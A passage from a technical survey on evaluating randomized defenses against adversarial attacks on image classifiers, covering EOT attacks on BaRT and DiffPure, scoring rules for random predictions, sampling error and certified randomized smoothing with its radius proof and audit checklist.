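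Tests on real networks support the trade-off. Gao and colleagues took a network with 96.9% clean accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and defended it with up to six random transformations, including blurs, swirls and added noise. They ran the same 200-step APGD attack, with one random draw per step, before and after fine-tuning the network on transformed images. Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy back above 90% and raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. According to the appendix, much of the robustness was lost before most of the accuracy returned.

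Gaussian noise gave a less complete result. In a CIFAR-10 test with σ = 0.25, a targeted attack succeeded on 1.1% of images before fine-tuning and 29.5% after. The network's clean accuracy before fine-tuning was only 14.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so its initial robustness had little value. Even after fine-tuning, the attack failed to push most images into the chosen class. These results don't establish whether an attack that accepts any wrong class would succeed on those images.

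### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The six transformations came from the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff, Sylvester and colleagues proposed in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2019). They could defeat each transformation when it was used alone, but they hoped that combining many weak defenses at random would make a strong one. BaRT has 25 transformations, including colour reduction, noise and changes to the image's frequency content. It picks up to ten for each image and applies them in random order with random settings.

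In NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, Raff and colleagues claimed up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work. This figure compares BaRT's 36% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, using ten transformations, with 1.5% for an adversarially trained Inception-v3 network. The ratio looks so large because the baseline is close to zero. The plain ResNet-50 that BaRT was built on had 76% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, so BaRT had apparently gained 36 points under attack and lost 11 points of clean accuracy.

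The attack averaged 40 draws per gradient, and the experiments used almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. But the attack used BPDA with small neural networks as stand-ins for the transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested these stand-ins on its own re-implementation of BaRT, because the original code was not public. The paper's attack used 40 steps with EOT on ImageNette at an ε of 16/255. In the table, "exact" means using the true gradients of the transformations, and "identity" means ignoring the transformations on the backward pass.

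| Version of BaRT | Clean accuracy | Stand-in networks | Identity | Exact gradients where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 transformations | 88.10% | 52.32% | 36.49% | 25.24% |
| Only the 21 differentiable ones | 87.43% | 65.28% | 41.25% | 26.06% |

The stand-ins did worse than ignoring the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a stand-in depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the stand-in can't imitate a crop that moves pixels much farther across a 224 × 224 image. It was trained on untouched images, but during the attack it receives images that earlier transformations have altered. And because BaRT chains its transformations, one bad stand-in can ruin the whole gradient, and averaging 40 draws doesn't correct this.

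### A stronger attack on random transformations

To separate randomness from missing gradients, Sitawarin and colleagues then built a version from differentiable transformations only and tuned its settings for robustness with an automated search. Their attack on this version changes three parts of the usual one:

- It averages the raw class scores over draws and maximizes the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. This gave less noisy gradients than averaging the cross-entropy loss.
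- On the backward pass, it reduces the gradient through each residual block relative to the shortcut around the block. The technique comes from work on transfer attacks, and it also made the gradients from different draws agree more.
- It uses AggMo, an optimizer that combines several momentum terms, each a running sum of past gradients that fades at its own rate.

On ImageNette, the usual EOT attack reduced accuracy from 89.04% to 70.79%, and the new attack reduced it to 6.34%. The paper's abstract gives these reductions as 19% and 83%, but they are percentage points. AggMo, the momentum method, reduced accuracy to 23% without the other two changes, which reduced it to 51% without momentum. Momentum is designed to reuse information from earlier draws, which takes no extra computation. A run of short steps has the same effect incidentally.

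AutoAttack barely affected the defense. Its standard version, with 10-draw EOT, left accuracy at 85.46%. Its version for randomized models, with 20 draws, left accuracy at 88.62%, about the same as no attack. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute part of the failure to AutoAttack stopping as soon as one draw is misclassified. The 76.63% in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* also came from the version for randomized models, which is a good reason to distrust that figure.

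The gap between attacks was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the usual EOT attack left accuracy at 33.83% and the new one left it at 29.91%. The defense may keep some robustness there. Sitawarin and colleagues also compared it with ordinary adversarial training, and then combined the two. TRADES in the table is a variant of adversarial training.

| Defense | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
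|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.41% | 0.00% | 95.10% | 0.00% |
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training alone | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES alone | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the random defense's robust accuracy by 11 points, but it remained below that of a fixed network with similar clean accuracy. On ImageNette, adversarial training added almost nothing. The likely reason is that training used only 50 attack steps, while the attack needs more than 1,000 before accuracy levels off. Training against a longer attack might work better, but Sitawarin and colleagues lacked the resources to try it.

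### How recent defenses test their randomness

Some recent papers still treat the extra computation that EOT requires as protection. *MOAT* (2026) combines random resizing with rounding to protect vision transformers from inputs that make them waste computation. It argues that EOT would slow attacks down and that rounding would make gradients less reliable. Defenses with these properties were broken in 2018, and the one-draw attack broke random resizing with 200 gradient computations. Those attacks aimed to cause wrong labels rather than waste computation, so they don't settle whether *MOAT*'s defense works, but they make its argument weak.

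*DRIFT* (2025) tests its filter-based defense with BPDA and EOT, using 40 steps and an ε of 4/255. On a ResNet-v2 network, it reports 60.19% accuracy under PGD and 58.73% under AutoAttack. The same tests reduced BaRT's accuracy to below 10% on two other networks, so the attack can break some random defenses. But 40 steps are far too few to show that the attack had converged on DRIFT, and the AutoAttack result adds little reassurance because AutoAttack has a poor record on random transformations.

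*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) is meant to defend against a weaker attacker, who sees the class scores but not the network, by multiplying the scores by a random number. The paper tests the defense with Square Attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaging 1, 5 or 10 queries per iteration in the main test and up to 100 in further tests. It reports that the defense still reduced the attacker's success rate by at least about 45%. This is a fair test against the attacker the defense was designed for, but a white-box attacker can ignore the defense because multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes the predicted class. Gao and colleagues likewise accept in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work, that randomness can hinder an attacker with few queries, but they found no evidence that it works against a white-box attacker.

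### Dividing a fixed number of gradient computations

Suppose an evaluator can afford $C$ gradient computations per image, divided into $k$ steps of $m$ draws, so that $km=C$. It helps to measure how noisy the gradient is first. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the gradients from two independent draws at the same image. If the gradients have similar lengths, an average of $m$ draws has a correlation with the true average gradient of about

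$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, one draw gives 0.71 and five give 0.91, so most of the budget should go to steps. With $\rho=0.08$, one draw gives 0.28, ten give 0.68 and a hundred give 0.95.

The lower value is realistic for very random defenses. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.08 between attacks on two fixed sets of random numbers, and 0.17 between EOT and one fixed set. It concludes that EOT behaves more like a transfer attack than one using the true gradient. But if these are gradient correlations, even the exact average gradient would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.08}\approx0.28$ with the gradient from a single draw, so 0.17 should be compared with 0.28 rather than with 1.

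The appendix by Gao and colleagues leaves the best split open. The results so far suggest this procedure:

1. Use exact gradients for every transformation that has them, and compare any trained stand-in with the identity.
2. On about 100 images, estimate $\rho$ and run the attack with $m$ = 1, 5, 10 and 20, setting $k=C/m$ each time.
3. Tune the step size separately for each split. Gao and colleagues tried 0.5/255 to 4/255, but one-draw attacks may need much smaller steps.
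4. Repeat the best splits with momentum.
5. Score each result on new draws with the defense's real decision rule, and keep the split with the lowest accuracy.
6. Run that split on the full test set, doubling first $k$ and then $m$ until neither reduces accuracy. If the computing budget runs out first, report that accuracy was still falling.

For a defense like BaRT, $C$ has to be large. In the slides for their talk, Sitawarin and colleagues recommend at least a few thousand steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that going from 1 draw to 5 made its transfer attack much more successful, while going from 5 to 10 added little and took far longer. With $C$ = 10,000, this suggests trying 2,000 steps of 5 draws first, since 500 steps of 20 draws would probably stop too early.

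## Scoring a defense that can answer the same input differently

When an attack on a randomized defense has finished, the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a correct answer, because the defense may classify the same attacked image correctly on nine draws and wrongly on the tenth. Let $p_j$ be the probability that it classifies attacked image $j$ correctly on one fresh draw. Four scores are in common use:

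| Score | What it estimates | Attacker it models |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per image | Mean of $p_j$ | Gets one attempt |
| Average over several draws | Mean of $p_j$, with less noise | Gets one attempt |
| Majority vote over $K$ draws | Share of images that win the vote | Gets one attempt at a defense that votes |
| Correct on every one of $N$ tries | Mean of $p_j^N$ | Resubmits the same image and needs one error |

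In a two-class problem where four attacked images have $p_j$ of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, robust accuracy is 67.5% by the first two scores. It is 75% by a vote over very many draws, and 34% if the defense must classify an image correctly ten times in a row.

Real defenses show gaps of this size. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attacked it in *DiffBreak*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under the same gradient attack was 17.19% when a single error in ten draws counted as a failure, and 39.45% by majority vote over ten draws.

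The vote is the right score only if the deployed defense votes, which multiplies the compute for every prediction by $K$. Kassis and colleagues recommend voting in deployment, and they reject the plain average because a few fragile images can dominate it. That objection seems wrong, since every image has the same weight in the average, and the average is exactly the success rate of an attacker with one attempt.

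Counting an image as correct only if the defense gets it right on every try lowers accuracy even without an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, ran DiffPure ten times on each of 512 unaltered CIFAR-10 images. It was right on 90.98% of the runs, but right all ten times on only 76.56% of the images. Their attack reduced these figures to 42.54% and 22.66%. *Keep It Real* (2025) found the same problem with diffusion-based purification, where random errors on otherwise correctly classified images made attack success rates hard to compare with those of other defenses. An evaluator can avoid most of the confusion by scoring clean and attacked images with the same rule.

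The average can't be converted into the repeated-try score afterwards. If every clean image had a $p_j$ of 0.9098, only 39% of them would survive ten tries. The measured 76.56% is much higher because the errors are concentrated on a minority of images. The evaluator therefore needs several draws per image, and Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate for $M$ tries takes at least $M$ draws. If $n$ of $N$ draws fail, the estimate is

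$$\binom{N-n}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $M$ draws that contain no failure. With one failure in ten draws and an attacker who gets five tries, this gives 0.50, whereas $0.9^5$ gives 0.59. Five is the number of attempts in their example of a laboratory with a face-recognition lock. A spammer may have no limit at all.

### The repeated-query argument

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that this attacker is a reason to avoid randomness altogether. They call the threat the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker resubmits the same image and needs to see only the predicted label. If the defense is right with probability $p$ on each independent try, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. With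 $p = 0.99$, that probability is 0.90 for 10 tries and 0.37 for 100.

If the defense instead fixes its random numbers once and reuses them for every prediction, it gives each image the same answer every time, so resubmitting an image doesn't help an attacker. An image is still classified correctly with probability $p$, averaged over the possible choices of random numbers. On average, both versions are equally accurate on the first try, but only the random version's accuracy falls with repeated tries.

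Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the results into groups of $n$, and took the most common label in each group as one prediction. This gave an error probability for each image, which they used to calculate accuracy after repeated tries. The random version was less accurate than the fixed-noise version at every $n$ they tested, including the 100 copies used in the original work on smoothing.

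Voting confines the damage to images near a decision boundary. If a network classifies 70% of an image's noisy copies correctly in a two-class problem, a vote over 100 copies is right about 99.998% of the time, and the chance that it is right on all of 100 tries is 99.8%. If the network classifies only 60% correctly, the vote is right 97.3% of the time, and the chance that it is right on all 100 tries drops to 6%.

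This experiment used images with no adversarial perturbation, so it measures how often ordinary noise eventually causes a mistake. It also left out smoothing's option to abstain when the vote is close, which would turn many of these mistakes into abstentions.

### Removing the randomness from three defenses

Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker by making fixed-noise versions of three randomized defenses and attacking both the original and fixed-noise versions with PGD.

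Randomized smoothing had the same robust accuracy with fixed noise as with fresh noise once the vote included about five noisy copies. The researchers conclude that the robustness comes from combining many predictions near the original image. They acknowledge that smoothing loses its certificate when the noise is fixed, because the proof depends on fresh noise.

The second defense uses an energy-based model, a network that also scores how much an image resembles its training data. The defense adds noise, then repeatedly adjusts the image to improve its score. Fixed and random noise gave nearly identical results at four perturbation sizes, with one, two or five of these processes running in parallel. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because fixing the noise leaves the long chain of adjustments in place. If the chain is what defeats PGD, the attack will fail equally on both versions.

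DiffPure, by contrast, was less robust with a single fixed noise pattern. Under APGD, it kept 67% accuracy with one pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. Rotating among three patterns was enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that one pattern preserves 76% of the original robustness, but the 21-percentage-point drop doesn't fit their broader claim that removing randomness leaves robustness intact.

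The 88% is suspicious because it is so close to DiffPure's clean accuracy, which *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured at 89.26%. The attack on the random version had apparently achieved almost nothing. Later attacks were far more effective, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83%. A defense that rotates three known patterns would be a good test of the attack, since the attacker can average over all three exactly.

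Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about randomness. They attacked a variant of DiffPure that draws noise both before and during the cleaning, using 20 PGD steps with 10 draws each on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, and varied what the attacker knew about the noise:

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise only | 45.41% |
| Noise during cleaning only | 35.25% |
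| All of it | 16.80% |

A white-box attacker would know a fixed noise pattern, so the last row applies to a fixed-noise version. Fixing the noise would probably make this defense much weaker against an attacker with one attempt. Some of the 30-point gap may still come from a weak attack on the random version, because an attack using 200 steps with 20 draws reduced its accuracy further, to 41.02%.

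### A grid search for deterministic defenses

A fixed defense also permits a check that doesn't depend on gradients. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six directions in image space, lay a grid over the allowed perturbations along those directions, and classify every grid point. They also run random sampling and PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid contains adversarial examples that PGD misses, PGD is following misleading gradients.

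They tried this on the network that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. This defense is deterministic, and Tramèr and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that it masks gradients. The percentages below are out of the images on which at least one method fooled the network.

| Search method | Undefended network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random sampling | 99% | 88% |
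| PGD, 1 run | 92% | 63% |
| PGD, 10 runs | 100% | 86% |
| PGD, 20 runs | 100% | 91% |

In six dimensions, the grid search found every vulnerable image on the defended network, while 20 runs of PGD found 83% of them. The grid had nine positions per axis, or up to 531,441 points per image. A random defense would have to be sampled several times at each point, so the method suits fixed defenses.

The search can expose gradient masking but can't establish robustness, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and six directions cover very little of that space.

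### Attackers who change their input

The repeated-query argument depends on the attacker sending the same image each time, which is a poor strategy against a deterministic defense. Suppose the attacker instead has 100 different candidates, each with an independent 1% chance of fooling the defense. The defense survives all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, the same as the random defense. Any candidate that succeeds will keep working, because the defense is deterministic. Real candidates tend to fail together, so accuracy should fall more slowly than in this example, but the attacker can also learn from each answer.

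Lucas and colleagues showed that randomness gives a defense another way to fail, because an attacker can resubmit the same input. They did not compare randomized and deterministic defenses under an equal number of freely chosen queries. Whether the randomized version is worse overall depends on how much the randomness slows the attacker's search for a good candidate input.

Randomness can considerably slow attackers who see only the defense's outputs. Many of these attackers estimate a gradient by evaluating the loss at two nearby images and dividing the difference by the distance $2h$ between them. If each loss value carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate has noise with standard deviation $\sigma/(\sqrt2\,h)$, which is very large when $h$ is small. Averaging 100 pairs of queries reduces this noise only tenfold.

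*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) tested a defense that adds Gaussian noise to a network's class probabilities. On 100 ImageNet images, a query attack succeeded on all of them without noise, on 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001, and on 2% with a variance of 0.01. Averaging up to 100 samples didn't restore the success of another query attack, but a white-box attacker overcame the noise with a few samples. Khan and colleagues note that the defense doesn't protect against transfer attacks.

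*PuriDefense* (2024) likewise calls randomness critical against query-based attacks. Lucas and colleagues accept that it helps there, and their recommendation to avoid it applies to white-box defenses. They also ask anyone who publishes a randomized defense to evaluate a deterministic version alongside it, which is useful even if the randomized version turns out to be better.

### Sampling error

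A test set is a sample, so the score would change somewhat with different images. For a robust accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images with one draw each, the 95% interval is approximately

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is 3.1 points with 1,000 images, 6.1 with 256 and 9.8 with 100. Evaluations of defenses that need a lot of compute often use only a few hundred images. Kassis and colleagues used 256, and they rightly dismiss a 1.17-point difference between two attacks because it amounts to three images.

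Two defenses can be compared more precisely if they are tested on the same images and compared image by image. Suppose a defense gets 52% of 1,000 images right and its static base model gets 50%. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 2 points, give or take 4.4. But if 30 images are right only with the defense and 10 only without it, the other 960 don't affect the difference, and the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. If those counts were 110 and 90, the margin would be 2.8 points and the gain could easily be chance. Comparing image by image therefore helps most when the two models fail on largely the same images, as a defense and its base model often do. Papers should publish how many images only the defense got right and how many only the base model got right, as well as the totals.

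Random draws add a second source of variation. With $m$ draws per image, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_j)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j(1-p_j)\big]}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of images and the second from the draws. If every $p_j$ is 0.5, repeating a one-draw evaluation on the same 1,000 images can move the score by about 3 points either way, and using ten draws per image reduces this to 1 point. If every $p_j$ is 0 or 1, extra draws don't change the score. Khan and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs, which reduces the noise from the draws but not the uncertainty from using only 100 images.

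Selection is a more serious problem because it pushes the score in one direction. An attack that tries many perturbations and keeps whichever one fooled the defense will often keep one that worked by chance. If 100 perturbations each have a 10% chance of causing an error, about ten will succeed on a single draw, and each of those will still fail 90% of the time on the next. Counting the image as broken therefore understates robust accuracy against an attacker who gets one attempt. This cannot happen with a fixed classifier, whose measured score is never too low on the images tested.

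The algorithm that Wang and colleagues published scores the current perturbation on ten draws at every step and returns the lowest score over as many as 150 steps. Each step uses unseen draws, as they point out, but taking the minimum still favours unlucky ones. For an image with a $p_j$ of 0.9 throughout, the lowest of 150 such scores would be 0.6 or less about 86% of the time. The effect on repeated-try scores is larger. If ten new draws at each of 100 steps all count, the attacker has had 1,000 tries instead of ten, and even an image with a $p_j$ of 0.99 at every step would almost certainly fail.

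The evaluator should let the attack choose one final perturbation per image by any method, then score that perturbation on random draws of the defense that the attack did not use to choose it. If the attacker can query the defense repeatedly, the evaluator should fix the number of tries beforehand and count every query that could have ended in success.

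## Telling certified randomized smoothing from uncertified randomness

All the scores in the previous section depend on the strength of the attack. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can avoid this dependence. Its vote counts yield a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction for that image. Many other defenses add noise, and some also take votes, but they have no such proof.

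Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took the idea from privacy research. Differential privacy adds enough randomness to a computation on a database that changing one record can hardly change the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its colour values as the records. Suppose a perturbation within the budget can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor $e^a$ plus a constant $b$. Then class $k$, with score $s_k$, stays in front whenever

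$$\mathbb{E}[s_k] > e^{2a}\max_{i\neq k}\mathbb{E}[s_i] + (1+e^a)\,b$$

The factor counts twice because a perturbation may lower the leading score and raise a rival's at the same time.

This condition is valid but stricter than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone, and later work builds on their formula.

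### The radius and its proof

Let $f$ be the underlying network. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when every colour value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of that class. If $p_A$ is above one half, $g$ keeps its prediction for every perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

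Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a fraction $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies.

To see why this holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. A perturbation moves the whole cloud by $\delta$ without changing its shape. The proof assumes only that $f$ predicts class A on at least a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, and it looks for the worst $f$ that fits this description. The worst $f$ predicts A exactly at the points that become rarest after the move. With two Gaussian clouds of the same width, how much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along $\delta$. So the worst $f$ divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson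 lemma from statistical testing.) After the move, the share of the cloud on A's side is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

If $\sigma = 0.5$, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28. A perturbation of length 0.5 leaves class A with at least 61% of the votes. This guaranteed share drops to 50% at length 0.64 and 24% at length 1.0.

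The argument doesn't involve gradients or any particular attack, so gradient masking can't inflate the radius. No larger radius can be proven without knowing more about $f$, because the worst-case $f$ is a possible classifier. A real network may still be robust well beyond $R$. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where $g$ never changes its prediction but the formula certifies only a tiny radius.

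### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it goes as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound $p_A$ from the count. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
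4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because picking the winner and measuring its share on the same votes would overstate the share. In the example above, a $p_A$ of 0.9 requires about 90,300 of 100,000 votes. The same share of only 1,000 votes would lower the bound to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

The number of samples also caps the radius. If all $n$ votes agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is 0.99993 for 100,000 samples, and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no image can get a radius above 1.91, however robust the prediction is. The cap is $3.20\sigma$ with 10,000 samples and only $4.35\sigma$ with a million.

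*Certified accuracy* at a radius $r$ is the share of test images that receive the correct label and a certified radius of at least $r$. Abstentions count as failures.

A deployed classifier can use far fewer noisy copies, since it needs only the label. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues classified an image in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when they used 10,000 copies. But the certificate describes the vote over infinitely many copies, so an attacker can still push the vote close to a tie inside the certified radius and make the deployed classifier abstain. Abstaining may be acceptable if a person looks at the undecided images, but not if the system must always answer.

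### What noise without the vote count provides

Suppose a defense adds the same noise but classifies only one copy. On the example image, it may be wrong 10% of the time before any attack. The proof still guarantees a correct answer with probability at least 61% after a perturbation of length 0.5. But this bound covers a single attempt, and the lower bound on the probability that ten attempts all give the correct answer is only 0.7%.

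Most randomized defenses lack even that bound. Random resizing and activation pruning don't add Gaussian noise to the input, so the formula doesn't apply to them, even with a majority vote. DiffPure does start by adding Gaussian noise, but the robust accuracies quoted for it earlier come from attacks rather than certified vote counts.

### Comparing a Euclidean radius with 8/255

The radius of 0.64 looks about twenty times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The comparison is meaningless because the norms differ. An attacker with the usual budget may change all 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image at once, and the largest such perturbation has a Euclidean length of

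$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.64 doesn't cover the 8/255 attacker's perturbations with norms between 0.64 and 1.74. It does cover changing a single colour value by 163 levels, which that attacker isn't allowed to do, so neither set of perturbations contains the other.

The radius must therefore be at least 1.74 to cover the whole 8/255 box. At a radius of 1.5, the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Cohen and colleagues' tests had a certified accuracy of 14%. The leaderboard's best result, 73.71%, is much higher, but it is an upper bound, while the 14% is a lower bound.

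The mismatch is worse for larger images. At 224 × 224 pixels, the corners of the 8/255 box are 12.2 from the original image. Even if all 100,000 votes agreed, certifying that distance would require noise with $\sigma$ = 3.2, more than three times the full colour range. A certified Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one colour level to every value of such an image.

Other noise distributions probably can't fix this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise which certifies an ℓ∞ budget for every possible base classifier must have a variance that grows with the number of colour values, so it eventually drowns out the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that, among distributions that treat each colour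 value independently and identically, Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on dimension. These results don't rule out certificates that use more knowledge of the particular network.

Tables that report small Euclidean radii as fractions of 255 are easy to misread. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, reports a certified accuracy of 79.78% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, six points above the leaderboard's best robust accuracy. The paper correctly labels its 8/255 as a Euclidean radius, which lets the attacker change one colour value by 8 levels or 64 values by one level each. The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, causes similar confusion. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 77.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, measured on a Raspberry Pi. Spread evenly over the image, that radius allows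 a change of a quarter of a level per colour value.

### Auditing a certified accuracy

A claim of certified accuracy needs all of the following:

- the noise distribution, its $\sigma$, and the scale of the colour values
- the norm and the radius
- the number of noisy copies and the error rate $\alpha$
- the number of test images, with abstentions and wrong labels counted as failures
- the clean accuracy at the same $\sigma$

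The auditor should then confirm that the defense draws fresh noise for every copy and uses the same $\sigma$ for every image. A denoiser or any other processing may follow the noise, because the proof holds for any $f$. Processing before the noise, or a $\sigma$ that depends on the image, needs its own proof.

The scale of the radii also needs checking. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a denoiser that expects colour values from −1 to 1, so they halved their radii to match earlier work. Forgetting this step doubles every radius. A radius above the cap can reveal such mistakes. With 10,000 samples and $\sigma = 0.25$, no radius can exceed 0.80. Consistent with this, the paper reports certified accuracy on ImageNet of 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 0% at 1.0.

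The paper's main table reports 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, but that result comes from a different classifier, with $\sigma = 0.5$, which scores 67.8% at radius 0.5. Choosing the best $\sigma$ for each radius is common practice, but no single classifier achieves every result in the row.

The certification error rate $\alpha$ usually has little effect on the reported certified accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.001$, Cohen and colleagues' correction reduces their 49% on 500 ImageNet images to about 48.0%, at 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, with a 95% margin of error of ±4.4 percentage points.

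An attack is still a useful check on the code. If attacking the averaged prediction inside the certified radius changes the labels of certified images more often than $\alpha$ allows, the implementation has a bug.

### Denoisers and the best results so far

Smoothing reduces accuracy because $f$ has to recognize very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 83% at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 47% at $\sigma = 1.00$. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds, since the denoiser and the classifier together count as $f$, but the results were worse than those of Cohen and colleagues.

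Carlini and colleagues replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model. Their method picks the diffusion step whose noise matches $\sigma$, rescales the noisy image to fit that step, denoises it once and classifies the result. A single pass worked better than the usual chain of many random steps, which tends to add details absent from the original. Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a classifier was right on 72.3% of images denoised by a standard diffusion model, compared with 60.1% of those denoised by a model trained on that noise level alone.

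The table shows certified accuracy at two Euclidean radii. The first three rows are the figures that Carlini and colleagues compiled from earlier papers.

| Method | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 16.0% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0% | 37.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33.0% | 14.0% | 41.0% | 19.0% |
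| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 62.8% | 46.6% |

The last row comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They search for noise that makes the denoised image hard to classify, then fine-tune the classifier on such images. They claim new state-of-the-art results, but they computed their ImageNet figures on only 100 images. The 74% has a margin of error of 8.6 points, so it isn't clearly better than Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% on 1,000 images.

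On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0, much of the apparent 11-point gain comes from the set-up. Hedayatnia and colleagues' own run of the earlier method, also with a fine-tuned classifier, reached 42.8%, so the new training accounts for about 4 points on 500 images. At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' 65.5% on the full test set remains the highest figure in the table, though they used a larger classifier with extra training data.

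Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to both denoise and classify images. On ImageNet, they report an average gain of 5.3 points over Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6 points at larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues compare their ImageNet results only with versions of the 2022 method, so it is unclear whether their approach is better than Lei and Berner's. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, returned to differential privacy to certify a multi-step denoiser that adapts to the image, and also report improvements on ImageNet.

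### The cost of certification

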